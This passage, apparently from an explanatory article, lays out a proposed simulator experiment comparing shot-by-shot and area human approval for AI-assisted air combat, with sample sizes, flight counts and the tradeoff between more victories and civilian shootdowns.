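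Every mission would need friendly and civil aircraft among the enemies so that it is possible to hit a wrong target. Some of the software's recommendations should be wrong, and the pilots shouldn't know which. Researchers would also vary how early the enemy appears and whether it jams the link, since the answer probably depends on both. They should randomize the order of the arrangements so that practice doesn't favor the last one. They would record losses, kills and wrong targets for each fight, and publish the scoring rules beforehand.

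Researchers would need about 390 fights for each of the four arrangements, or 1,560 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between winning 50 percent and 60 percent of them. At 15 minutes each, the fights would take 390 hours in a simulator, which a large program could easily manage. Repeating them in the air at the X-62A's rate of 27 intercepts in eight flights would take about 460 flights. A smaller series of flights could instead check whether pilots respond as quickly in a real cockpit as they do in the simulator.

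Kendall proposed something similar at the July 2026 event. According to Military Times, he said intensive simulation could show what decisions operators make and whether their interventions are necessary. The test would support his 2023 claim if teams that need approval for each shot lost clearly more often, including when they had detected the enemy early.

An air force might still face a hard choice after seeing the scores. Suppose teams using area approval win 60 fights in 100 but shoot down three airliners, while teams using shot-by-shot approval win 50 and shoot down none. The air force would have to decide how many extra victories, if any, could justify shooting down the airliners.
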